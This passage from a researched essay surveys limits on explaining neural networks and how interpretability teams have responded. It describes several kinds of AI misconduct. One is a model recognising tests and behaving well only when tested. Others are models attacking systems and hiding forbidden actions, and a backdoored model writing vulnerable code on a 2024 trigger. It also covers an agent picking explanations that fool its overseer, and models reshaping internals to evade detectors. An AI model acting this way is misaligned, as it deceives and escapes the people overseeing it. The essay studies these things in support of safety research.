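| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 | 180 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5 |

All the circuits found with proofs held. Requiring proofs made the circuits at most about three units larger on average, but computing them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

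These experiments set the neurons outside the circuit to zero, which may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Hadad and colleagues therefore also looked for circuits that work under any activity the other neurons could have on inputs in a given region. This took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits they found by setting the other neurons to zero met this requirement.

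Hadad and colleagues also worked out when removing units one at a time gives a minimal circuit. This search can fail when two units cancel each other. In one of their examples, the output combines y with two copies of x by XOR, and the copies cancel, leaving y. Removing either copy changes the output, so the search keeps both, although removing both at once would leave it unchanged. This can't happen if adding units to a sufficient circuit never breaks it, and one pass through the network then finds a minimal circuit. They proved that certain combinations of their guarantees have this property.

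Finding the smallest circuit takes more work, but researchers have found a way to do it without trying every circuit. They look for "blocking sets", groups of units whose removal makes the network fail even if all the other units remain. In the small network with neurons A to D, the smallest blocking sets are A with D, and B with D. Any sufficient circuit must include at least one unit from every blocking set. D belongs to both, so D alone is the smallest circuit.

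Choosing the fewest units that cover all the blocking sets is NP-hard, but existing solvers often do it quickly. Hadad and colleagues considered only blocking sets of up to three units. This still gave a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and some of the circuits they found were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller ones exist. So the exact problem can sometimes be solved on small trained networks, even though it is hard in the worst case. But current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, and the proofs cover only small regions around the chosen images.

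## Limits on simple and faithful explanations

Some limits on explanations would remain even if computers were fast enough to find the smallest circuit in any network. Popular methods for scoring each input's contribution to an output discard information that users often want, so models that behave very differently can get identical scores. An explanation much simpler than a model also can't match the model on every input. This second limit is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open how good an explanation can be if a few errors are allowed. Several recent papers have still drawn broad conclusions from it about regulation and AI safety.

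### Completeness and linearity

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a credit score of 60, and the applicant wants to know why. A feature attribution method assigns part of the score to each input, such as +40 for income and −10 for debts. It measures these contributions against a baseline, which might be an imaginary applicant with no income or the average of everyone in the training data.

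SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two of the most common methods. SHAP fixes the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's average output, and averages the results over every possible order. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

Both methods meet two conditions. Completeness requires the attributions φ of the p features to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

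φ<sub>1</sub> + … + φ<sub>p</sub> = f(x) − E[f(X)].

When a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, linearity requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Many people consider SHAP and Integrated Gradients more reliable because their scores meet these conditions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the same conditions make the scores unreliable for answering some common questions.

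A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to equal the output minus the baseline output. The table gives four models' scores at different incomes (in thousands of dollars). The applicant's income is 50 and the baseline income is 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 40 | Score at 50 | Score at 60 | Attribution | Effect of earning slightly more |
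|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 | +40 | Raises the score |
| B | 20 | 70 | 60 | 50 | +40 | Lowers the score |
| C | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | +40 | None |
| D | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 0 | Raises the score |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution, although they differ on what the applicant wants to know. Models A and D behave identically near the applicant but have different attributions. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't mean income is irrelevant.

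The theorem extends this to models with any number of features. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide which of two ways a model behaves near an example, such as rising or falling. Let p be the lowest probability of a right answer among all models that behave in the first way, and q the lowest among those that behave in the second. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for interpreting its scores,

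p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves a half for each. The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the region in question, and that the possible models include some that can vary freely outside that region, as those in the table do. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Extra features don't help, because the possible models include some that depend on only one feature, and linearity reduces these to the one-feature case.

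Since p and q are minimums over all models, this is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that attributions are useless for a typical trained network, and they are accurate for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For the model f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. If a = 1, the attribution is −0.64, even though increasing x increases the output. If we draw a from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the attribution has the wrong sign about 31% of the time.

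### Experiments and a direct alternative

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three were collections of small images. They took 20 test examples from each dataset, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether the attributions predicted if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

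SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler methods sometimes did much better, including the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the example being explained. On images, every method did about as poorly as guessing.

The image results are less damaging than they look, because people usually use attributions to find important regions and rarely care about a small change to one pixel. The results on tabular data are more worrying, because a rejected loan applicant may well ask whether to raise or lower a particular feature.

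Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials that took SHAP-type attribution scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem may not strictly cover this case, since a rule has only two values, applied or not. But the inference can still fail, because a rule might help when combined with some rules and harm when combined with others, making its average contribution zero.

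Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model directly. Running the model once more with an income of 60 distinguishes models A, B and C. Direct queries can also come with a guarantee. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, about a dozen random checks give a better than 90% chance of detecting this, without false alarms. Ten features that may change together require roughly 20,000 checks. The number of checks grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits a bank's model with ten inputs but not a question about every pixel in an image at once.

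### What happened to attribution methods

There is little direct evidence about whether the theorem changed practice. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) still describes methods of this kind as "widely used" and as the most prominent way to get an explanation, in a version dated November 30, 2026, almost four years after Bilodeau and colleagues first released their proof. These remarks come from an introduction, not a survey of users, but they suggest that the theorem has not displaced the methods. Earlier criticism, such as Cynthia Rudin's 2019 call to stop using such explanations for high-stakes decisions, had not displaced them either.

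Theorists have begun to ask when these explanations work. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's prediction alone does not rule out. They proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can have extra leaves that change the SHAP scores but are too small to affect the predictions on the other inputs we check. This remains true for any finite number of SHAP explanations. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. Gradients similarly become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast they can change.

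Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the negative result comes from treating every function in a huge class as possible. Real trees have finite depth, but knowing the depth limit may not help much, because a tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves and an explanation counts as "informative" if it rules anything out. Günther and colleagues accept that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is not enough.

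If a bank tells a rejected applicant which successful application is closest to theirs, the applicant learns that every closer application would also fail, even if the bank's model is very complicated. But this holds only for the closest one, and practical methods search for a nearby successful application without guaranteeing that none is closer. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change that alters a neural network's decision is NP-complete, which suggests why.

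Günther and colleagues think attribution methods can give helpful hints for exploring data or debugging code, but that people affected by high-risk decisions need more reliable explanations. This is a sensible reading of the theorems. Their own results cover only tabular data, and they leave language models for later work.

### Explanations much simpler than the model

An explanation may also be too short to include everything a model does. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a model f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f. Its "Complexity Gap" theorem states that an explanation g must give a different output from f on at least one input if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant.

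The proof is by contradiction. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f. But no program that short can compute f, because K(f) is the length of the shortest program that does.

The theorem guarantees only one error. Rao also gives a lower bound on the size of the error, but the bound applies to the worst input and equals the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a model that answers yes or no, the bound adds nothing, since a single wrong answer meets it. If the outputs can be any real numbers, they can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so the bound is zero.

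Allowing a small error can make an explanation much shorter. Suppose a model takes 30 yes-or-no inputs, which have about a billion combinations, and follows a simple rule except on 1,000 arbitrary combinations. Listing the exceptions takes about 21,000 bits. An explanation that omits them is that much shorter and is wrong on fewer than one combination in a million.

Permitted errors don't always help so much. If a model has memorised a long list of coin tosses, an explanation that may get 1% of them wrong still needs about 92% of the full length. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that 99% accuracy on a task may take far less information than 100%, and uses a measure of complexity that depends on the accuracy required. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) proves that there are exactly three possibilities when we try to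 approximate a yes-or-no classification by a decision tree that uses a given set of simple features:

- No tree can reach every desired level of accuracy.
- Trees can reach any level short of perfection, but no general formula limits how deep they must be for a given accuracy.
- Some fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy short of perfection, whatever the distribution of the data.

In the third case, going from 90% to 99.9% accuracy never requires a tree deeper than that fixed limit. So the extra complexity needed for higher accuracy depends heavily on the model and on the features people can understand.

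An explanation with few errors can still leave out a rare danger, such as the vulnerable code that one model wrote when given a 2024 date, but mentioning the danger would take only one more sentence. If researchers know about the most dangerous behaviour, the Complexity Gap theorem doesn't prevent a short explanation from covering it.

### Suzuki and Wang's four conditions

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue that a model can't perform well on a complex task and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. They don't define interpretability, but assume that an explanation must be short for people to understand it.

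For a question x and a correct answer y, their theorem says roughly that

(−log<sub>2</sub> of the probability the model gives y) + (length of the explanation in bits) ≥ C(y | x),

where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. A standard method of data compression can encode y in about as many bits as the first term. Together with the explanation, this code makes a program that produces y, so the total can't be much less than the length of the shortest such program. If the answer is complex and the model gives it a high probability, the explanation must be long.

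The bound is weaker than the four-way conflict suggests. A program can always simply contain the answer, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. If the model's answer to a question is 3,000 characters long, the theorem can't require an explanation of that answer to be much longer, and most people could read 3,000 characters in a few minutes.

We get a stronger limit by applying the same argument to many questions at once. Suppose a model reliably answers a million unrelated factual questions, each with an answer that takes 20 bits to specify. A completely faithful explanation of the whole model must then contain about 20 million bits, or roughly half a million words. Large language models store far more information than this, so nobody could read a complete account of one.

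Suzuki and Wang make a similar point about published models. A model's weights and code together are a completely faithful explanation of it, but even a small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, has 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night, at about 4 billion bits a year, would need about 14 years to read them.

Still, an explanation doesn't have to be short to be useful. A telephone directory is long and has too little pattern to be shortened much, but it's easy to use because people look up only the entries they need. An explanation of a language model might similarly consist of a short account of how it retrieves facts and a very long table of those facts. The theorem doesn't address whether real models can be divided so neatly, which remains an open question.

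Suzuki and Wang treat only completely faithful explanations and leave partly faithful ones for future work. Other researchers already allow for some error. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines faithfulness up to a chosen tolerance and measures how many bits an explanation needs. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that three aims for sparse autoencoders conflict: a compact code, accurate reconstruction of the model's activity, and features that each have a single meaning. If two concepts nearly always occur together, one feature for both can give a more compact code than two separate ones. As with Arrow's theorem, a researcher can then decide which aim to relax, and by how much.

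### From theorems to policy

Rao uses the Complexity Gap theorem to argue that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible explanation error at once. The proof assumes that the lower bound on error eventually exceeds any negligible amount as models become more complex. But that bound is the smallest difference between two outputs, which doesn't depend on the model's complexity. The theorem therefore supports Rao's claim only if "negligible" means no error on any input. An explanation that is wrong once in a billion cases would fail that test, though most regulators would presumably accept it.

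Rao also suggests that the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, while other rules require accuracy. But "sufficient transparency" need not be complete. A doctor can interpret a warning about a patient without being able to predict the model's output for every possible patient.

Rao's practical recommendations are better than the argument for them, and would be good advice even without the theorem. Rao recommends that regulators state how complex an explanation may be and how much error it may contain, set stricter limits for riskier uses, and ask for different explanations for different purposes. An auditor and a rejected applicant, for example, do need different explanations.

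Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incompletely faithful. That is reasonable for general-purpose chatbots, but for small models with simple tasks it goes further than the theorem, which allows complete faithfulness when the task is not complex. Regulators also cannot tell from this assumption how incomplete an explanation has to be, and missing one case in a billion is very different from missing half.

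Cheng (2026) draws the most ambitious conclusion in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. Cheng cites the Complexity Gap theorem and calls the paper's conclusion stronger, but argues for it differently. If people could fully explain a language model, they would have a set of readable rules that described all its behaviour. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of 1980s program that applied rules collected from human experts. Because expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng argues that no such set of rules exists, and infers that the valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

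The history of expert systems shows only that the rules people managed to write down were inadequate, not that every possible set of readable rules would be. Even if no set of rules could describe a whole model, rules might still describe many of its valuable capabilities, because being valuable is different from being unexplainable. Adding numbers correctly is valuable, and schoolchildren learn the rules for it, while a network that has memorised random labels has no short explanation and no practical value.

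Cheng also argues that discrete rules can't describe a system in which many continuous quantities affect one another, and compares language models to a butcher in the *Zhuangzi* (a classic of Chinese philosophy) whose skill no manual could teach. But discrete rules do describe a language model exactly, because it runs on a digital computer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits. There are just far too many rules for anyone to follow.

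Cheng concludes from this thesis that developers should rely less on training models to have good intentions and more on restricting what the models can do, for example by controlling their access to files and networks. Cheng still values interpretability research for reducing the most dangerous gaps in our understanding. Restricting access is a sensible precaution while nobody can explain large models well, even if their valuable capabilities later turn out to be explainable.

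## How interpretability and safety researchers have responded

Negative theorems have had little visible effect on what interpretability researchers work on. In 2025 and 2026, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both turned away from trying to explain whole models, but they gave practical reasons, such as slow progress and urgent safety problems. Among researchers who discuss theoretical limits, some would plan safety work around those limits, while others think trained networks are much more orderly than the worst case. The evidence of order is encouraging, but it comes from networks whose training did not particularly reward concealment.

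Many people thought interpreting neural networks was impossible long before theorists proved anything about circuits. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom held that these networks were inscrutable "black boxes". Mechanistic interpretability still grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

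### Why two leading teams changed course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and it listed several obstacles. Networks seem to store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons (superposition). Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity with persistent errors. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which obscures what the disabled component did. Models also increasingly work through long tasks with tools, which makes their behaviour harder to explain.

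None of these obstacles is a theorem, though compensation by other components is a practical form of the identifiability problem.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity with a given number of active features. The score improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a better score would allow anyone to do. The team learned more from specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model has facts about a particular person.

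Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable version of it in current models, and trying the simplest methods first. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this work as one of the cases that had influenced him.

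The model's true rate of misbehaviour outside tests could be higher than 8%, because subtracting the direction only partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. The rate could also be lower, because the intervention itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main goal had been to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more attention to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Another is that reading what a model writes may become less informative. Claude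 Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both reasons concern how soon interpretability is needed, not whether a full explanation is possible.

Nanda has sounded more pessimistic elsewhere. Wiblin summarises him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", for technical and practical reasons. The team is more cautious in its written statement, and accepts that ambitious projects might still work with more time and investment.

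Theory does appear in the field's own surveys, but not as an organising idea. Barez and colleagues discuss identifiability as one of several concerns about sparse autoencoders. They then describe six approaches to research, which they compare by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs:

- solving measurable safety problems
- seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms
- studying how models develop during training
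- tracing the causes of their behaviour over time
- asking models to interpret themselves
- automating the research

None of the six is defined by a negative theorem, although Barez and colleagues also write that Minsky and Papert's results contributed to the temporary decline of neural networks.

### Practical objections and replies

Critics of mechanistic interpretability have mostly relied on its record too. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who had left the field out of a 2021 list of AI safety research problems, called DeepMind's disappointment "entirely foreseeable". Another complained that researchers were giving up on fundamental science. This commenter argued that people who insist on a plan that produces useful results within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how others would use their theories.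 Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports DeepMind's side of this argument, because the team spent months improving a score that it couldn't interpret. But the team wouldn't have discovered some of the autoencoders' uses if everyone had worked only on problems they could already define. Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring freely for a limited time, two weeks in their own case, and then looking for a task that could show whether an idea is right.

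In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to several objections, of which the closest to the theorems is that faithful explanations of complex models must become too complex to use. Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. This is a good reason to look for partial explanations, since doctors understand the heart well enough to treat it without knowing what every cell is doing. Suzuki and Wang's theorem makes it unlikely only that anyone could read a complete explanation of a large model, and the comparison with biology doesn't show otherwise.

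Potts also disputes the objection that interpretability hasn't improved AI. He points out that Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing image classifiers in 2013 to build one of the best classifiers of the time. More recently, researchers improved state space models, an alternative to transformers, after studying induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. Potts argues that analysis can help people find systems that scale, in reply to those who say that scaling up simple systems always beats careful design. For example, transformers can handle much longer texts today partly because researchers worked out what was wrong with the original way of representing each word's position.

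Potts found the objection about safety the hardest to answer. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the cause informally, and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody needed to find a circuit to do this. In August 2025, Potts wrote that interpretability still had no safety success story. On this view, someone assessing a model's risks should rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour for now, but also invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working. Later that year, the Sonnet 4.5 tests did stop working, and looking inside the model helped.

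### Starting from what is impossible

Brcic and Yampolskiy give theorems a much larger role. They want safety research to start from the limits of AI and work inwards to current technology, instead of reacting to each new system. Researchers would list the properties they want, use theorems to rule out impossible combinations, and look for a solution among the rest. They could do some of this before anyone knows what advanced AI will look like. Economists have made good use of Arrow's theorem in a similar way.

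How much this helps depends on whether people need what a theorem rules out. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that undecidability and related limits rule out "100% guarantees" of safety but still allow guarantees of a high probability. Their survey lists the claim that some AI decisions can't be explained as unproved, because the argument for it assumes that an explanation has to be a proof. In discussing a theorem about predicting superhuman AI, they ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough. A regulator would need to know that, and the answer would have to come from evidence about how often particular methods fail. They also recommend keeping people involved in decisions and making it possible to undo what an AI system does, which are both sensible even without the theorems.

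Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey also sketches a proof of a new result about explanations. Suppose an AI system explains a decision, which a person then approves or rejects. The full record of the computation is too long to check, so the system gives a shorter explanation, and it can usually choose among several that fit. If an AI purchasing agent picked a supplier because the supplier had promised it more computing power, it could mention only the supplier's low prices. A dishonest system gains more from such choices if it has a good model of the person checking. They note that a separate explainer is harder to exploit, because the system must also predict the explainer's behaviour.

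The result assumes dishonesty and doesn't estimate how likely it is. But it raises the possibility, which the theorems about worst-case networks leave out, that a capable system might deliberately make its own behaviour hard to explain correctly.

### Choosing easier questions

DeepMind's team has in effect followed Adolfi and colleagues' advice to look for questions that fast algorithms can answer, though without relying on the theorems. Finding a direction from one pair of prompts takes two runs of the model, but finding the smallest circuit for the same behaviour may be infeasible.

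Hardness theorems would not have led anyone to expect DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Researchers were able to train autoencoders on very large models, but the results were less useful than they had hoped. The theorems are more helpful to someone who has already decided to look for circuits and has to choose which kind.

The answer to an easier question may also leave out what a safety researcher needs to know. Lindsey's team could look for a direction associated with tests because they already suspected that the model recognised tests. To find a danger that nobody has thought of, researchers have to search a model without knowing what they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders are one of the few tools that help with this. Such a search is harder to replace with a simple question that has a fast algorithm.

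### Evidence that trained networks are orderly

If trained networks have a simple structure, their explanations may be much easier to find than in the worst case. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued for such structure in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He disputes the theory of superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. One famous neuron, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If such mixtures are arbitrary, researchers can't learn much from individual neurons and need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

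Much of the original evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, 99 to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds. In a well-known example Cammarata had helped to publish, a network seemed to store a car in neurons for dogs. He now thinks this interpretation was mistaken, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons to detect cars.

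The results for language models are more surprising. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a recent Chinese model, he separates each neuron's positive and negative activity into two "poles".

| What Cammarata found | Share of poles in Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with related minor ones | About 90% |
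| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2 to 4% |

In this account, many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's function expands step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Others come from poor tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often predicted that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

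Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as one job. The second choice is a weakness, since people can find a connection between almost any two ideas if they try. A control would help, as it did in the argument about the census. Judges could rate how closely the jobs in each set are related without knowing whether the set came from one neuron or several. In November 2026 Anthropic researchers reported separately that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. That supports part of the argument, although a neuron could still have unrelated jobs on different occasions.

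This optimism has attracted commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI was attracted by a claim about real networks rather than a theorem, though one negotiation is weak evidence about funding in general.

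Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different features. If Cammarata is right, researchers can avoid this problem by studying neurons, which are the same for everyone who examines the model. DeepMind's team would also have to drop superposition from its list of obstacles, but long tasks and components that compensate for one another would remain.

The hardness theorems would still apply to a network whose neurons were all readable. In the network that turns the clique puzzle into a search for circuits, every neuron has an obvious function, such as detecting that two particular people are both present. Finding the smallest circuit is still hard because it requires choosing the right combination of neurons. But one sentence is enough to describe what the network does, so readable neurons may let researchers understand a network without solving the problems that theorists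 proved hard.

### Networks under pressure to hide something

Other safety researchers think the worst case matters because training might lead to it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for methods that would work on any network that training could plausibly produce. In one of its thought experiments, an AI system guards a diamond, and people train it to say whether the diamond is still there, marking its answers by looking at camera footage. A system that answers truthfully based on its own information gets good marks, but so does one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. If the people are sometimes fooled, the second system gets better marks because it repeats their mistakes. Training can therefore favour a system that gives misleading answers, even if deceiving people is not one of its goals.

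A similar problem can arise when developers act on what they find inside a model. If they penalise the model whenever a detector finds signs of a dangerous plan, training might remove the plan, or it might change how the model represents the plan so that the detector no longer responds. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can deliberately conceal behaviour in certain networks so well that no efficient inspection would reveal it. This doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce such a network.

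*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit how much harm could be hidden in the details that an explanation omits. It borrows the idea of renormalisation from physics. Physicists can describe a magnet by replacing each small block of atoms with its average magnetic direction, then repeating this with larger blocks. For some systems, they can prove that the discarded details hardly affect the system as a whole. Greenspan and colleagues would choose a behaviour and an acceptable error, keep the features of a network that affect the behaviour most, and calculate how much the rest could change it.

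Limiting the effect of each omitted detail separately does not guarantee that their combined effect is small. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 features, each of which can raise or lower a safety score by 0.00001. If their effects are independent and equally likely to go either way, the total is usually around 0.001. If a rare input makes all the effects go in the same direction, the total is 0.1, a hundred times as much. Tests on ordinary inputs would probably never show the larger figure.

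Greenspan and colleagues say current tools can't give guarantees about what they miss. Their proposal is still a research agenda, and they expect it to work first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They also think a probabilistic guarantee is more achievable than a strict one. A strict guarantee would be a form of verification, which is NP-hard in general. However, a probabilistic guarantee about typical inputs may not cover an input that an attacker chose, or one that a model uses as a signal to behave differently.

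Cammarata's evidence is relevant to these worries. If nearly all the neurons in ordinary models are readable, a group of unreadable ones in a new model would be suspicious. Nobody would notice such a group in a network full of neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of features.

But even if only 3% of poles are unexplained, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would have 60,000 of them. In Yavuz's experiments, changing just 12 neurons could alter some of a language model's answers. If a harmful behaviour depended on 12 particular poles, an audit of 1,000 poles chosen at random would have only about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Automated tools could examine every neuron, but they usually label a neuron by the text that activates it, so a label may look complete but omit a second function that only a rare phrase triggers. The tool that misread the Titanic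 neuron made it look messier than it was, and a similar mistake could make another neuron look too tidy. A model could also produce harmful behaviour through an unusual combination of neurons that each have a clear and harmless label.

Networks that behave deceptively provide more relevant evidence. Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in tests, and a simple method found internal activity linked to this. Nanda and colleagues describe researchers training a hidden goal into a model and asking colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Sparse autoencoders have helped with that task. A simple classifier also detected the 2024 trigger in the models trained to write vulnerable code. These cases suggest that researchers can detect things inside a model that don't show in its behaviour.

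None of these models seems to have been under pressure to remove the internal signs, though. Researchers could test this more directly by training two models to have the same hidden goal and penalising one of them whenever a detector could read that goal from its activity. Investigators who didn't know which model was which could then look for the goal in both, using neurons as well as methods that weren't part of the penalty. If they did equally well on the two models, Cammarata's evidence would count for much more in safety work. If they found the goal only in the unpenalised model, developers would have a reason to keep some of their detectors out of training.
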